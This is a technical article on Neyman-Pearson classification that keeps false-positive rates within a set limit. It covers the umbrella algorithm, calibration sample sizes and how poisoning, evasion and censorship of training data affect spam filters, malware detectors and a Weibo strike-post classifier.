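# Neyman-Pearson classification under adversarial manipulation: keeping false-positive rates bounded when attacks change the data

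## Limiting false positives, and what an attacker can change

Neyman-Pearson classification is a method for building a two-class classifier when one kind of error matters more than the other. The user sets a limit on the rate of the more serious error, say 5%, and then seeks the classifier that makes the other error as rarely as possible within that limit. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published the underlying theory in 1933 for statistical hypothesis tests, and others have since applied it to radar, disease screening, spam filtering and network security. In some of these settings, an adversary such as a spammer or an intruder has a strong incentive to tamper with the examples used to build the classifier or with the items it has to sort. This tampering may push the rate of the more serious error over the limit, even if the classifier stays within it on unaltered data.

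### Two error rates and their weighted average

Class 0 is the class the user wants to protect from misclassification, such as legitimate mail in a spam filter or harmless traffic in an intrusion detector, and class 1 is the other class. The false-positive rate, or type I error, written R0, is the probability that an item of class 0 is classified as class 1. The miss rate, or type II error, written R1, is the probability that an item of class 1 is classified as class 0. The detection rate, which statisticians call power, is one minus the miss rate. Each error rate is defined within a single class, so neither depends on how common the classes are.

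Most learning methods ignore this distinction. They rely on empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the training data, whichever class those errors fall in. Over the whole population, the quantity they try to make small is

R = P(class 0) × R0 + P(class 1) × R1

The total error weights each class's error rate by that class's proportion, which need not reflect how much harm the error does. If class 0 is rare, even a very high R0 adds little to the total.

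*Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) and *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) both illustrate this with a one-dimensional example, in which every item has a single score x. Scores in class 0 follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and scores in class 1 follow N(2,1). The user wants R0 to be at most α = 0.05. When the classes are equally common, the threshold that minimises overall error is 1, halfway between the means, and R0 is 0.159, about three times the limit. If class 1 becomes twice as common as class 0, the error-minimising threshold falls to 0.653 and R0 rises to 0.257, even though the distribution of class 0 scores has not changed.

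In general, the error-minimising threshold here is 1 + ½ ln(P(class 0)/P(class 1)). With nine class 1 items for every class 0 item, the threshold falls just below zero and flags 54% of class 0, even though the overall error is only about 7%. If the proportions are reversed, R0 falls to 1.8%, well within the limit, but 54% of class 1 goes undetected.

The same pattern appears in real data. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2015), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings*, trained classifiers on gene-expression profiles from a German trial of neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer. They put the 56 high-risk patients in class 0 and the 190 low-risk patients in class 1, so a false positive was a high-risk patient classified as low-risk. Averaged over 1,000 random splits, penalised logistic regression misclassified 53% of high-risk patients and 10% of low-risk ones, and naive Bayes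 misclassified 31% and 15%. A support vector machine misclassified 60% of one class and 57% of the other, which is worse than tossing a coin and hard to explain by class proportions alone. The Neyman-Pearson method they proposed, with the false-positive limit set at 5%, cut the false-positive rate to 3.8% but misclassified 76% of low-risk patients.

The meaning of "positive" varies between papers. A doctor would normally call the presence of disease a positive finding, but in the neuroblastoma study the "false positives" are the dangerous cases that the classifier misses. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, use "positive" for the malicious class. The review *Imbalanced classification* (2020) calls class 0 negative and uses it for the rarer class, but warns that medical writers may call that same class positive. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson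 Classification with Indecisions*, number the classes 1 and 2 and protect class 1. Here, class 0 always means the class whose misclassification the user limits, whatever it contains.

### The Neyman-Pearson objective and lemma

The Neyman-Pearson (NP) objective takes the two rates apart again:

minimise R1 subject to R0 ≤ α

The Neyman-Pearson criterion does not depend on the class proportions. Scott (2005), in *Performance measures for Neyman-Pearson classification*, counts this among the method's main advantages, because training data often contain the classes in the wrong proportions. For example, the proportion of sick people is much higher among a research hospital's patients than in the general population.

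If the user knew both class distributions exactly, the Neyman-Pearson lemma would give the solution, known as the NP oracle. The oracle flags an input as class 1 if its likelihood ratio, the density of that input under class 1 divided by its density under class 0, exceeds a constant C. The constant is chosen so that a share α of class 0 has a ratio above C. If many inputs have a ratio of exactly C, the oracle in the general form of the lemma also flags a random fraction of them, just enough to bring the false-positive rate up to α. Smooth distributions such as the normal don't require this step.

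Flagging a region of inputs adds its class 0 probability to the false-positive rate, which may not exceed α, and its class 1 probability to the true-positive rate. The likelihood ratio is how much the true-positive rate rises per unit of false-positive rate added. The best rule therefore flags the inputs with the highest ratios first and stops when the false-positive rate reaches α.

The proof compares the oracle with any other rule that respects the false-positive limit. On inputs that only the oracle flags, the ratio is above C, so the other rule loses more than C units of detection for each unit of false-positive rate it avoids. On inputs that only the other rule flags, it gains at most C units of detection for each unit of false-positive rate it adds. Because the oracle already uses the whole limit, the other rule cannot add more false-positive rate than it avoids. Its detection rate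 therefore cannot exceed the oracle's.

In the running example, the likelihood ratio at x is e^(2x−2), which increases with x, so a threshold on the ratio is equivalent to a threshold on the score. The right score threshold is 1.645, because 5% of N(0,1) lies above it. The corresponding threshold on the ratio is 3.63.

| Rule | Class mix | Threshold | R0 | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors | equal | 1 | 0.159 | 0.84 |
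| Fewest errors | class 1 twice as common | 0.653 | 0.257 | 0.91 |
| NP oracle, α = 0.05 | any | 1.645 | 0.05 | 0.64 |

Tightening the limit on false positives sharply reduces detection. At α = 0.01, the oracle would detect only 37% of class 1. No rule can keep both error rates at 5% in this example, because the two distributions overlap too much. Rava and Gang criticize NP classification for the same problem in practice. On a well-known set of criminal-recidivism data, with a 25% limit on type I error, the miss rates were well above 25%. They propose letting the classifier abstain on doubtful cases, which keeps both error rates low among the cases it decides and leaves the rest for someone else to assess.

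All of this assumes that the distributions are known. In practice, the user has only a finite sample, and choosing a threshold from it that keeps the true R0 below α is a separate problem.

### The trouble with putting a price on each error

Cost-weighted (or cost-sensitive) learning is an older way to handle cases where one kind of error is more serious than the other. The user assigns a weight c0 to each false positive and c1 to each miss, and minimises c0 × P(class 0) × R0 + c1 × P(class 1) × R1. The solution is again a threshold on the likelihood ratio, this time at (c0/c1) × (P(class 0)/P(class 1)).

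The two approaches therefore use the same family of rules. With equal classes, a cost ratio of 3.63 reproduces the NP threshold of the running example exactly. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (Tian and Feng, 2021) uses this connection to solve NP problems with more than two classes through cost-weighted ones. The approaches differ in the information the user has to supply. The ratio of 3.63 comes from the two distributions, and a user would not arrive at it by considering the harm of a false alarm. If class 1 became twice as common as class 0, the ratio needed to keep R0 at 5% would be 7.26. One variant drops the class proportions from the cost formula, which removes this dependence but still does not control R0.

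The costs of classification errors are often hard to set. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) gives the anxiety and pain that follow a wrong diagnosis as examples of harms that are hard to quantify precisely. Zhao and colleagues add that people may disagree about the costs or doubt whether assigning them is morally acceptable. A hospital or network operator can more easily state and defend a limit on false positives.

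A hard limit can be too strict, though. Scott observes that many practitioners would tolerate an R0 slightly above α if the miss rate fell a good deal in return, and suggests scoring classifiers by R1 plus a penalty of (R0 − α)/α for any excess. By this measure, the NP oracle of the running example scores 0.36 and the error-minimising rule for equal classes scores 2.33 (lower is better). The penalty reintroduces a kind of weight on false positives, but it applies only above the limit, and the choice of α already fixes it.

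### What an attacker can change

A limit on R0 carries over from the data used to set the threshold to later items only if the class 0 items in both come from the same distribution. Barreno and colleagues call the general form of this condition the stationarity assumption, and point out that an attacker with some control over either set of data can easily break it. The attacker can try to change five things.

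- The class proportions. Someone deletes or injects items of one class, as a censor does with social-media posts. If the items that remain look like the ones that went, R0 and R1 for any fixed rule stay as they were and the NP oracle does not move, although the error-minimising threshold does.
- The labels. The examples stay, but some carry the wrong class. Class 1 items under a class 0 label can push the threshold up, which costs detection and leaves R0 lower than the user intended.
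- The training or calibration examples themselves. This is poisoning. It matters a great deal which set the attacker reaches. Bad training examples spoil the score, and a threshold set afterwards on clean class 0 data can still hold R0 down, at some cost in detection. Bad examples in the calibration sample, the class 0 items that the user keeps out of training in order to set the threshold, go straight to the limit itself.
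- Class 1 inputs at the time of use. This is evasion, the spammer's misspelt sales pitch. No class 0 item changes, so R0 stays put and detection suffers. If every class 1 score in the running example dropped by 1, the detection rate at the NP threshold would fall from 0.64 to 0.26.
- Class 0 inputs at the time of use. If every class 0 score rose by 1 instead, R0 would go from 0.05 to 0.26. An attack of this kind raises false alarms directly, without touching the training data.

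Barreno and colleagues classify attacks similarly, by whether they influence training, whether they aim to cause misses or false positives, and whether they target one item or a broad class. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute, also classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

### Poisoning a spam filter to block legitimate mail

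An attacker may want a spam filter to produce more false positives. In the classic demonstration, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter then popular with ordinary users. They considered two motives. A spammer might want to make the filter so unreliable that its owner switches it off, and a company bidding for a contract might want its rivals' bids to go to the spam folder.

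SpamBayes scores each word by how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the scores of a message's most informative words into a number between 0 and 1. By default, it labels the message spam above 0.9, legitimate up to 0.15 and "unsure" in between. The attacker sends messages that contain an entire dictionary. The user's system correctly labels them as spam, so the training data contains no wrong labels, but training on them slightly raises the spam score of every word in the dictionary.

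This takes few messages, as a calculation with the filter's formula (before smoothing) shows. If the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a word occurs in 2 of the spam messages and 20 of the legitimate ones, the word's spam score is 0.09. Adding 101 dictionary messages to the spam raises the score to 0.83.

Nelson and colleagues got the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail by controlling 1% of the training messages and using a word list drawn from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. They do not say whether the 36% includes mail marked "unsure", which they regard as nearly as bad for the user. The 1% also makes the attack look somewhat smaller than it was, because its messages were very long. At 2% of messages, the attack messages contained over six times as many words as all the original mail. A narrower attack used 300 messages aimed at one expected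 email. It changed the classification of 60% of the targets even when the attacker could guess only 30% of the words, though the percentage is rough because there were only 20 targets.

SpamBayes had fixed thresholds and no limit α, so the study did not show an NP guarantee failing, but one of the defences comes close to testing one. Nelson and colleagues held back half of the training mail and used it to reset the thresholds, hoping that the attack had raised all scores without changing their order. Legitimate mail then never went to the spam folder, and only a moderate amount became "unsure". But almost all of the spam also became "unsure", even at 1% contamination. Resetting the thresholds controlled the false-positive rate but not the loss of detection, because the poisoned scores no longer separated the classes.

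*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea beyond SpamBayes to malware detectors that learn from labels supplied by antivirus products. Small alterations to harmless programs raised the average number of antivirus engines that flagged them from none to about 26. When the altered copies made up 0.06% of the training data per target, the trained detectors flagged between 87.5% and 97.5% of 30 targeted programs in their original form, depending on the source of the labels. The team trained these detectors itself in a laboratory setting. The detectors' accuracy on ordinary test files hardly changed, so a routine check would have missed the attack.

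A limit on R0 would not have prevented this either. R0 is an average over all of class 0, so thirty programs among many thousands barely change it. A detector can stay within its 5% limit and still flag one developer's product every time.

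## How a finite sample can guarantee the limit

A user who doesn't know the class distributions can still count errors on the training examples. The user considers only the classifiers in a given family that flag at most a fraction α of the class 0 examples, and picks the one that misses the fewest class 1 examples. Cannon, Howse and colleagues analysed a rule of this kind in *Learning with the Neyman-Pearson and min-max criteria* (2002), and Scott and Nowak extended the analysis in *A Neyman-Pearson approach to statistical learning* (2005).

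### Counting errors on the training data

These early guarantees allow the true false-positive rate to slightly exceed α. Rigollet and Tong (2011), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification, Convexity and Stochastic Constraints*, explain how the 2002 procedure works. It raises the false-positive limit on the training data by half a chosen tolerance, so a 5% limit with a tolerance of one percentage point becomes 5.5%. The best classifier in the family then very probably meets the raised limit, in which case the chosen classifier has no more training misses than the best one. If the family is not too rich for the sample size, training error rates are also close to true error rates for all its members at once. With high probability, R1 is therefore close to the best achievable, and R0 is at most α plus the full tolerance.

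Dropping the tolerance does not reliably bring R0 under the limit. Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 items each from the running example, and set the threshold to the lowest value that left at most 5% of the class 0 examples above it. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true R0 below 5%. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the false-positive rate over five parts of the data, did no better. Both procedures estimate the correct threshold, 1.645, and their estimates fall below it about as often as above it.

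When the classifier also has to learn how to combine several features, R0 exceeds the limit even on average. Yijian Huang shows this in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* for linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. In simulations with three and six biomarkers, the classifier was constructed to be right on 95% of the protected class in the training data, but its average accuracy on new items of that class was below 95%.

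Huang attributes the shortfall to over-optimism, the tendency of a fitted model to look better on its training data than on new data. The search for the best weights favours combinations that happen to give the class 0 training examples low scores, so the threshold that suits those examples is too low for new ones. The bias shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3), where n is the sample size, while the random error in the threshold shrinks only as n^(−1/2), so in large samples the bias is smaller than the random error.

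### What a strict limit can cost

A user who wants R0 to be at most α, with no tolerance, has to impose a tighter limit on the training data. Rigollet and Tong prove that the tighter limit can reduce detection in a way that no amount of data will fix. In their example, the inputs of both classes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The family consists of weighted votes between two simple classifiers, one that flags nothing and one that flags every input up to α.

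A weighted vote between these two can produce only two rules. One flags exactly the inputs up to α, so R0 is α and the miss rate is 1 − α. The other flags nothing, so R0 is 0 and the miss rate is 1. If the user requires R0 to be even slightly below α, only the rule that flags nothing qualifies, and its miss rate is higher by α, however large the sample and however small the tightening. This holds even for someone who knows the true distributions, so the loss comes from the tightened limit rather than from estimation error.

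The example is contrived. The two classes have the same distribution, so no classifier could tell them apart, and the loss is only α. The example also depends on a family with no rule whose R0 lies between 0 and α. In the running example, the threshold can move by any amount, and lowering R0 from 5% to 4% reduces detection only from 64% to 60%. The proof rules out a guarantee of near-optimal detection for every distribution and every family of classifiers, but a strict limit on R0 is still achievable, often with a modest loss of detection.

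Rigollet and Tong also offer a method that respects the limit. They replace the count of errors with a convex loss, a smoother penalty that is never smaller than the error count and is easier to minimise. They then tighten the limit on the average class 0 loss from α to

α − κ/√n, with κ = 4√2 × L × √ln(2M/δ)

Here n is the number of class 0 examples, M is the number of simple classifiers being combined, and L is the steepest slope of the loss. Then R0 is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. Detection, measured by the same convex loss, approaches the best the family can achieve as both samples grow.

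The constants make this guarantee hard to use. With the hinge loss (L = 1), two simple classifiers and α = δ = 0.05, κ is 11.8, so the tightened limit is negative, and therefore impossible to meet, until the user has about 56,000 class 0 examples. So many are needed because the guarantee must hold for every weighted combination of the classifiers at once.

### The umbrella algorithm

Tong and colleagues avoid that problem by using separate data to set the threshold. After training, the scoring function is fixed and only the threshold remains to be chosen. They call their method an umbrella algorithm because it works with any classifier that produces a score, including logistic regression, support vector machines, random forests and neural networks. It has five steps.

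1. Split the class 0 examples at random into two halves. Keep all the class 1 examples for training.
2. Train the scoring function on one half of class 0 and all of class 1. Higher scores should point to class 1.
3. Apply the function to the n class 0 examples in the other half, which form the calibration sample, and sort their scores from lowest to highest.
4. Find the smallest rank k for which a binomial variable with n trials and success probability 1 − α is at least k with probability no greater than δ.
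5. Use the k-th lowest calibration score as the threshold, and classify a new item as class 1 if its score is higher.

The binomial condition comes from a short argument. Let q be the score that a share α of class 0 exceeds, which is the threshold the user would set if the class 0 distribution were known. A threshold lets R0 exceed α exactly when it lies below q. The k-th lowest calibration score lies below q exactly when at least k of the n calibration scores do. Each score independently has probability 1 − α of lying below q, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution. The probability that R0 exceeds α is therefore

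v(k) = P(Binomial(n, 1 − α) ≥ k) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n−j), summed over j from k to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples out of n. The formula is exact when scores are continuous. If many items share the same score, the true probability may be lower, so the limit still holds. A higher rank reduces v(k) but raises the threshold and costs detection, so the algorithm takes the lowest rank that keeps v(k) within δ.

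The proof does not depend on the shape of the class 0 distribution or the quality of the score. A scoring function that returned random numbers would still meet the limit on R0, but it would flag class 1 items no more often than class 0 items.

A single random split may produce a classifier with a high miss rate, so the algorithm can repeat the split several times and combine the resulting classifiers by vote. The proof covers only a single split, but in simulations by Tong and colleagues, voting over several splits kept R0 under control and lowered both the average miss rate and its variability.

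### How many calibration examples it takes

The safest rank available is k = n, which puts the threshold at the highest calibration score. R0 then exceeds α only if all n scores fall below q, which happens with probability (1 − α)^n. If even this is greater than δ, no rank will do. The user therefore needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For α = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 58.4, so the calibration sample needs at least 59 examples. With an even split, that means 118 class 0 examples in total. With δ still at 0.05, a stricter limit of 1% needs 299 calibration examples, and a limit of 0.1% needs 2,995.

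When events are rare, even a 5% limit can be unattainable. Tong and colleagues applied their method to data from the Early Warning Project, which assesses the risk of mass atrocities worldwide. Only 60 of the 6,365 observations preceded the start of a state-led mass killing, and these formed class 0. Using half of them for calibration gives a sample of 30, but a 5% limit with δ = 0.1 requires at least 45. The analysis suggested that random forests would need a limit of about 20% to keep the miss rate at or below 40%.

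They reached that figure by inverting the binomial formula to find, for each rank, the lowest limit that the calibration sample could support with probability 1 − δ. They then used held-out class 1 examples to calculate upper and lower bounds on the detection rate at that rank. The resulting chart lets a user who has no fixed α in mind compare the detection rates possible at different limits.

For a calibration sample of 100 and a limit of 5%, the candidate ranks compare as follows.

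| Rank of threshold | Calibration scores above it | Average R0 | Probability that R0 exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | 5.9% | 0.616 |
| 96 | 4 | 4.95% | 0.436 |
| 98 | 2 | 3.0% | 0.118 |
| 99 | 1 | 2.0% | 0.037 |
| 100 | 0 | 1.0% | 0.006 |

With δ = 0.05, the algorithm chooses rank 99, so only one of the 100 calibration examples lies above the threshold, although the limit would seem to allow five.

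The 100 sorted scores divide the number line into 101 gaps, counting the two open ends, and a new class 0 score is equally likely to land in any of them. Two gaps lie above the 99th score, so the average false-positive rate R0 is 2/101, or about 2%. For the k-th of n sorted scores, the average is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1).

This caution makes the classifier miss more class 1 items. In the running example, a threshold with an R0 of 2/101 detects 48% of class 1, while the oracle detects 64%. A larger calibration sample narrows the gap. With 1,000 examples, the chosen rank is 962, the average R0 is 3.9%, and a threshold at that rate detects 59%.

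### On average or with high probability

Rank 96 in the table gives a weaker kind of guarantee. Its R0 is just under 5% when averaged over all the calibration samples the user might have drawn, but 44% of those samples give a threshold whose R0 is above 5%. Some of these are well above the limit, and the average stays below it because other samples give an R0 well under 5%.

Huang calls the two goals control in expectation and control in probability. Control in expectation suits someone who recalibrates often or runs many separately calibrated classifiers, because high and low rates then offset one another. Conformal p-values, a tool for novelty detection, also provide this type of guarantee for a single test item. A hospital that calibrates one classifier and uses it for years has more reason to want control in probability, because if its threshold is too low, every later patient faces the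 higher error rate.

Neither guarantee makes a violation impossible. At rank 99, about one calibration sample in 27 gives an R0 above 5%, and the user cannot tell from the sample whether this has happened. Separate test data would help only partly because, as Scott points out, any estimate of R0 from data has its own chance error.

### Classifiers that use all the data for training

Holding out half of class 0 leaves fewer examples for training, which makes the score less accurate, especially when class 0 is small. But if the same examples both train the score and set the threshold, their scores are no longer independent, and the binomial formula fails.

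*Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) replaces the held-out sample with the assumption that both classes follow multivariate normal distributions with different means and the same covariance matrix. Under this model, the correct threshold for a fitted linear score depends only on the class 0 mean and the covariance matrix. The method uses all the data both to fit the score and to estimate this threshold, and corrects for the resulting bias. It then adds a safety margin equal to the estimated standard error multiplied by the normal quantile for 1 − δ. The probability of staying within the limit is approximately 1 − δ, and the approximation improves as the sample grows.

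One test of the new method used 50 examples per class, three features, a limit of 5% and δ = 0.1. The umbrella algorithm needs 45 of the class 0 examples for calibration, which leaves five for training. Over 1,000 repetitions, it had an average R0 of 2.2% and missed 61% of class 1. The new method had an average R0 of 3.1% and missed 45%, while an oracle would miss 33%. An older method that splits the data but also assumes normality was far more conservative, with an R0 of 0.4% and a miss rate of 76%.

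The simulated data were normal, as the method assumes, so the comparison favours it. Wang and colleagues also report that it controlled R0 better than its competitors on a set of spam emails whose features were clearly not normal. That is encouraging, but one data set cannot replace a proof for every distribution. Every class 0 example also influences both the score and the threshold, so the user has no separate calibration sample that could stay clean if someone corrupts the training data.

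Huang uses a different method for linear classifiers, which estimates the threshold's over-optimism and subtracts it without assuming normality. The method repeatedly splits the data in half, computes the threshold within each half, and compares it with a cross-validated threshold. The average difference estimates the bias at half the sample size. Since the bias shrinks as n^(−2/3), multiplying this estimate by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63, gives the bias for the full sample. The final classifier still trains on all the data. The basic version aims to meet the limit on average, and another aims to meet it with high probability. The theory behind the correction applies to large samples, whereas the binomial formula is valid at any sample size.

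### Leaving doubtful cases undecided

None of these methods limits the miss rate. Rava and Gang's abstaining classifier limits both kinds of error by using two thresholds. It assigns an item to class 0 if its score is below the lower threshold and to class 1 if its score is above the upper threshold. It makes no decision on items with scores in between.

The limits apply to what they call selective error rates, which count only the items that receive a decision. For class 0, the selective rate is

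P(flagged as class 1) / P(flagged as class 1 or assigned to class 0)

with both probabilities taken within class 0. Dividing by the share of decided items matters, because a classifier that hardly ever decided would otherwise appear to make very few errors. A selective rate of at most 5% also means that the classifier flags at most 5% of all class 0 items, so this limit is at least as strict as the usual one.

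In the running example, thresholds of 0.09 and 1.91 bring both selective rates to 5%. The classifier then flags 2.8% of class 0 and 54% of class 1, and leaves 43% of each class undecided. Whether this is better than the oracle's 64% detection depends on what happens to the undecided items. If a doctor can examine them, few class 1 cases may be missed. If the system lets them all through, the detection rate is only 54%.

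Choosing two thresholds from data is harder than choosing one, because a search over many pairs may find one that looks good only by chance. Rava and Gang test each pair on a calibration sample that contains both classes. For each class, they link all the tests to a single martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its current one. The probability that this process ever crosses a critical level can be calculated exactly, and this probability bounds the chance that any unsuitable pair passes. They therefore need no extra penalty for the number of pairs they try. The final classifier decides every item that at least one passing pair would decide. With probability at least 1 − δ, both its selective error rates are within their limits.

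### The assumption about future items

The umbrella algorithm's guarantee assumes that the calibration examples and future class 0 items are independent draws from one distribution. The proof needs the calibration scores to be independent and identically distributed so that the number of them below q follows a binomial distribution. It also needs future class 0 items to come from that same distribution so that the share of them above the threshold is at most α. The guarantee on R0 does not depend on the class proportions or on the distribution of class 1. Rava and Gang also allow class proportions to change, but they limit both kinds of error, so they need the distribution within each class to stay the same.

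Repeated items are enough to break independence. Suppose a calibration sample of 100 legitimate emails contains 50 different messages, each appearing twice. The score at rank 99 is then the highest of 50 distinct scores, so the probability that R0 exceeds 5% is 0.95^50, or 7.7%, instead of 3.7%. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm requires independent data and leave an extension to dependent data for later work.

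A change in the distribution after calibration can do more damage, and a large calibration sample does not protect against it. In the running example, a threshold with the average R0 for 100 calibration examples lies at 2.06, 0.41 above the oracle's, so later class 0 scores could all rise by 0.41 before R0 reached 5%. With 1,000 calibration examples, the corresponding threshold is 1.76, and a rise of 0.12 is enough to bring R0 to 5%. The extra data improves detection by moving the threshold closer to the oracle's, but this leaves less room for class 0 to change. The violation probability δ covers only bad luck in drawing the calibration sample, not tampering with that sample or with later inputs.

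## Censored social-media posts: when class proportions are distorted

Analysts who use social media to follow strikes in China see only the posts that censors have left online. Xia and colleagues studied this problem on Sina Weibo, a microblogging platform. They put posts about actual strikes in class 0 and posts that use the word "strike" in another sense in class 1. A false positive is therefore a strike post that the classifier discards as irrelevant, and a miss is an irrelevant post that it keeps for someone to read.

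Censors delete posts from class 0, and outsiders cannot tell what share is missing. Xia and colleagues describe censorship that follows no fixed rules and tightens during political meetings and in regions with more unrest. Platform companies want traffic and do not fully comply with the government's demands, while local officials may bribe company staff to delete embarrassing posts. An analyst is therefore unlikely to be able to estimate the deletion rate and correct for it.

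### Why the error-minimising rule moves

Xia and colleagues describe the distortion of each class with a deletion rate, the share of the class that is deleted, and an injection rate, the share that is artificially added. The net distortion rate is the deletion rate minus the injection rate, written β0 for class 0 and β1 for class 1. If censors delete 20% of strike posts and others add fake ones equal to 10%, β0 is 10%. The theory uses only net rates because the remaining data do not show how much deletion and injection offset each other.

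The main assumption is that distortion changes the number of items in each class but not the distribution of features within each class. This holds if the deleted items are a random sample of their class and the injected items have the same feature distribution as the rest of their class.

Let π0 and π1 be the original class proportions, and f0(x) and f1(x) the densities of an input x under the two classes. To make the fewest errors, a classifier should flag x when class 1 is the more probable source, which means when π1 f1(x) is greater than π0 f0(x). Rearranged, the rule flags x if

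f1(x)/f0(x) > π0/π1

After the distortion, the amounts of class 0 and class 1 are proportional to (1 − β0)π0 and (1 − β1)π1. The densities have not changed, so the new rule flags x if

f1(x)/f0(x) > (1 − β0)/(1 − β1) × π0/π1

According to the study's first theorem, deleting class 0 items lowers the threshold on the likelihood ratio, so the classifier flags more items from both classes.

Collecting more data does not help. Suppose an analyst has every surviving post and finds one strike post for every two irrelevant ones. The classes may originally have been equal in size, with half of the strike posts deleted, or nothing may have been deleted. The surviving posts are the same in both cases, but the right threshold for the original population is 1 in the first and ½ in the second.

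### Why the NP oracle stays put

By the second theorem, the NP oracle is the same before and after the distortion. The oracle's threshold is set so that a share α of class 0 has a likelihood ratio above it. The ratio depends on f0 and f1, and the share depends on f0 alone. Neither depends on the class proportions, so β0 and β1 don't affect the oracle.

An analyst can therefore calibrate a classifier under one censorship rate and use it under another. The umbrella algorithm also keeps its guarantee, as long as the surviving class 0 examples are still independent draws from f0. Detection can still worsen in practice, because heavy deletion leaves fewer examples for training the score and setting the threshold.

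Xia and colleagues also give a formula for the damage to the error-minimising rule when both classes are normal with the same covariance matrix, the classes are originally equal in size, and only class 0 loses items. If D is the distance between the class means in standard deviations, the false-positive rate is

R0 = Φ(−D/2 − ln(1 − β0)/D)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. In the running example, D is 2. Deleting half of class 0 raises R0 from 0.159 to 0.257, the figure given earlier for a population in which class 1 is twice as common. Deleting 95% raises it to 0.69. Classes that overlap more suffer more:

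| Distance between means | R0 with no deletion | R0 with half of class 0 deleted | R0 with 95% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| 2.83 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

Overall accuracy hides the problem, as in the earlier example of a rare class 0. With 95% of class 0 deleted in the running example, the error-minimising rule misclassifies only 3.9% of surviving posts but discards 69% of the strike posts.

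### The Weibo experiment

For the final version of their study (2021), Xia and colleagues obtained about 10 million posts from 2012 on public issues and social events. They filtered these using seven Chinese terms for strikes and boycotts, which left 221,229 posts, and then drew five random samples of 2,500 posts each. Four samples came from Guangdong, a coastal province with many strikes, with one for each quarter of the year. The fifth came from Gansu, Qinghai and Xinjiang, inland regions where earlier research had found especially heavy censorship.

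Many of the filtered posts had nothing to do with labour disputes, because people also write that a phone, a lift or their own brain has "gone on strike". The team first paid online workers to label the posts, but the labels contained many errors. Two Chinese-speaking experts then labelled all 12,500 posts and put 3,237 in class 0.

A topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, reduced each post to ten numbers, each measuring how strongly the post drew on one topic. Three of the topics clearly concerned real disputes: student boycotts, strikes at companies, and strikes by taxi and bus drivers. Xia and colleagues trained five standard classifiers on these numbers, then applied the umbrella algorithm to each, with α = 0.2 and δ = 0.3. They averaged the results over 100 random splits of the sample from Guangdong's first quarter.

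| Method | R0, ordinary | Miss rate, ordinary | R0, NP version | Miss rate, NP version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised logistic regression | 0.914 | 0.005 | 0.196 | 0.427 |
| Naive Bayes | 1 | 0 | 0.193 | 0.482 |
| Support vector machine | 0.816 | 0.014 | 0.179 | 0.598 |
| Random forest | 0.684 | 0.047 | 0.184 | 0.502 |
| Sparse linear discriminant analysis | 0.825 | 0.014 | 0.194 | 0.423 |

The ordinary classifiers missed most of the strike posts. Naive Bayes discarded every post, and even the random forest lost more than two-thirds of the strike posts. The NP versions all had an average R0 (the share of strike posts missed) below 20%, but they kept between 42% and 60% of the irrelevant posts.

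Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much effort it takes to read the posts. Out of 100 posts with the same mix as the full data set, about 26 concern strikes. The NP version of sparse linear discriminant analysis would keep about 21 of those and 31 irrelevant posts, leaving about 52 posts to read instead of 100. The ordinary version would keep about 6 posts and lose 21 of the 26 strike posts. Xia and colleagues consider overlooking a strike that might spread much worse than the extra reading.

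A stricter limit of α = 0.1 made the filter much less useful. Average R0 fell to 8.3–9.7%, but miss rates rose to 65–81%. Discarding 10% of posts at random would give a miss rate of 90%, so the weakest method was only slightly better than chance.

The team also simulated a change in censorship by making class 0 half as common in the training data as in the test data. R0 for the ordinary methods rose to between 0.82 and 1, while R0 for the NP versions stayed between 0.166 and 0.185. The NP versions' miss rates rose from 42% to 49% for the best method and from 60% to 73% for the worst, because they had fewer strike posts to learn from.

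A 2018 version of the study also included posts about corruption, with allegations against particular officials in class 0 and general comments in class 1. The final version omits these posts.

These experiments show that the umbrella algorithm works on real text with unbalanced classes, but they provide much less evidence about censorship. The test posts, like the training posts, had survived the censors, so the measured R0 is the share of surviving strike posts that the classifier discards. Nobody measured how it would treat the deleted ones. To simulate tighter censorship, the researchers removed strike posts at random, which made the main assumption true by construction. The high error rates of the ordinary methods also don't measure the effect of censorship, because people often use the word "strike" loosely, so class 1 would probably have been larger than class 0 anyway.

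### Deleting the right five examples

An attacker who can choose which examples to delete needs to remove very few. Suppose the user has 105 calibration examples from class 0 and sets α = δ = 0.05. The attacker deletes the five with the highest scores. The user sees only the remaining examples, applies the rule for n = 100, and sets the threshold at the 99th lowest score.

That score is also the 99th lowest of the original 105, so by the formula for average R0, the expected false-positive rate is (106 − 99)/106, or 6.6%, instead of about 2%. R0 exceeds 5% if at least 99 of the 105 original scores lie below the 95th percentile of the class 0 score distribution. The probability that R0 exceeds 5% is about 0.73, compared with 0.037 for 100 untampered examples or after a random deletion of five examples.

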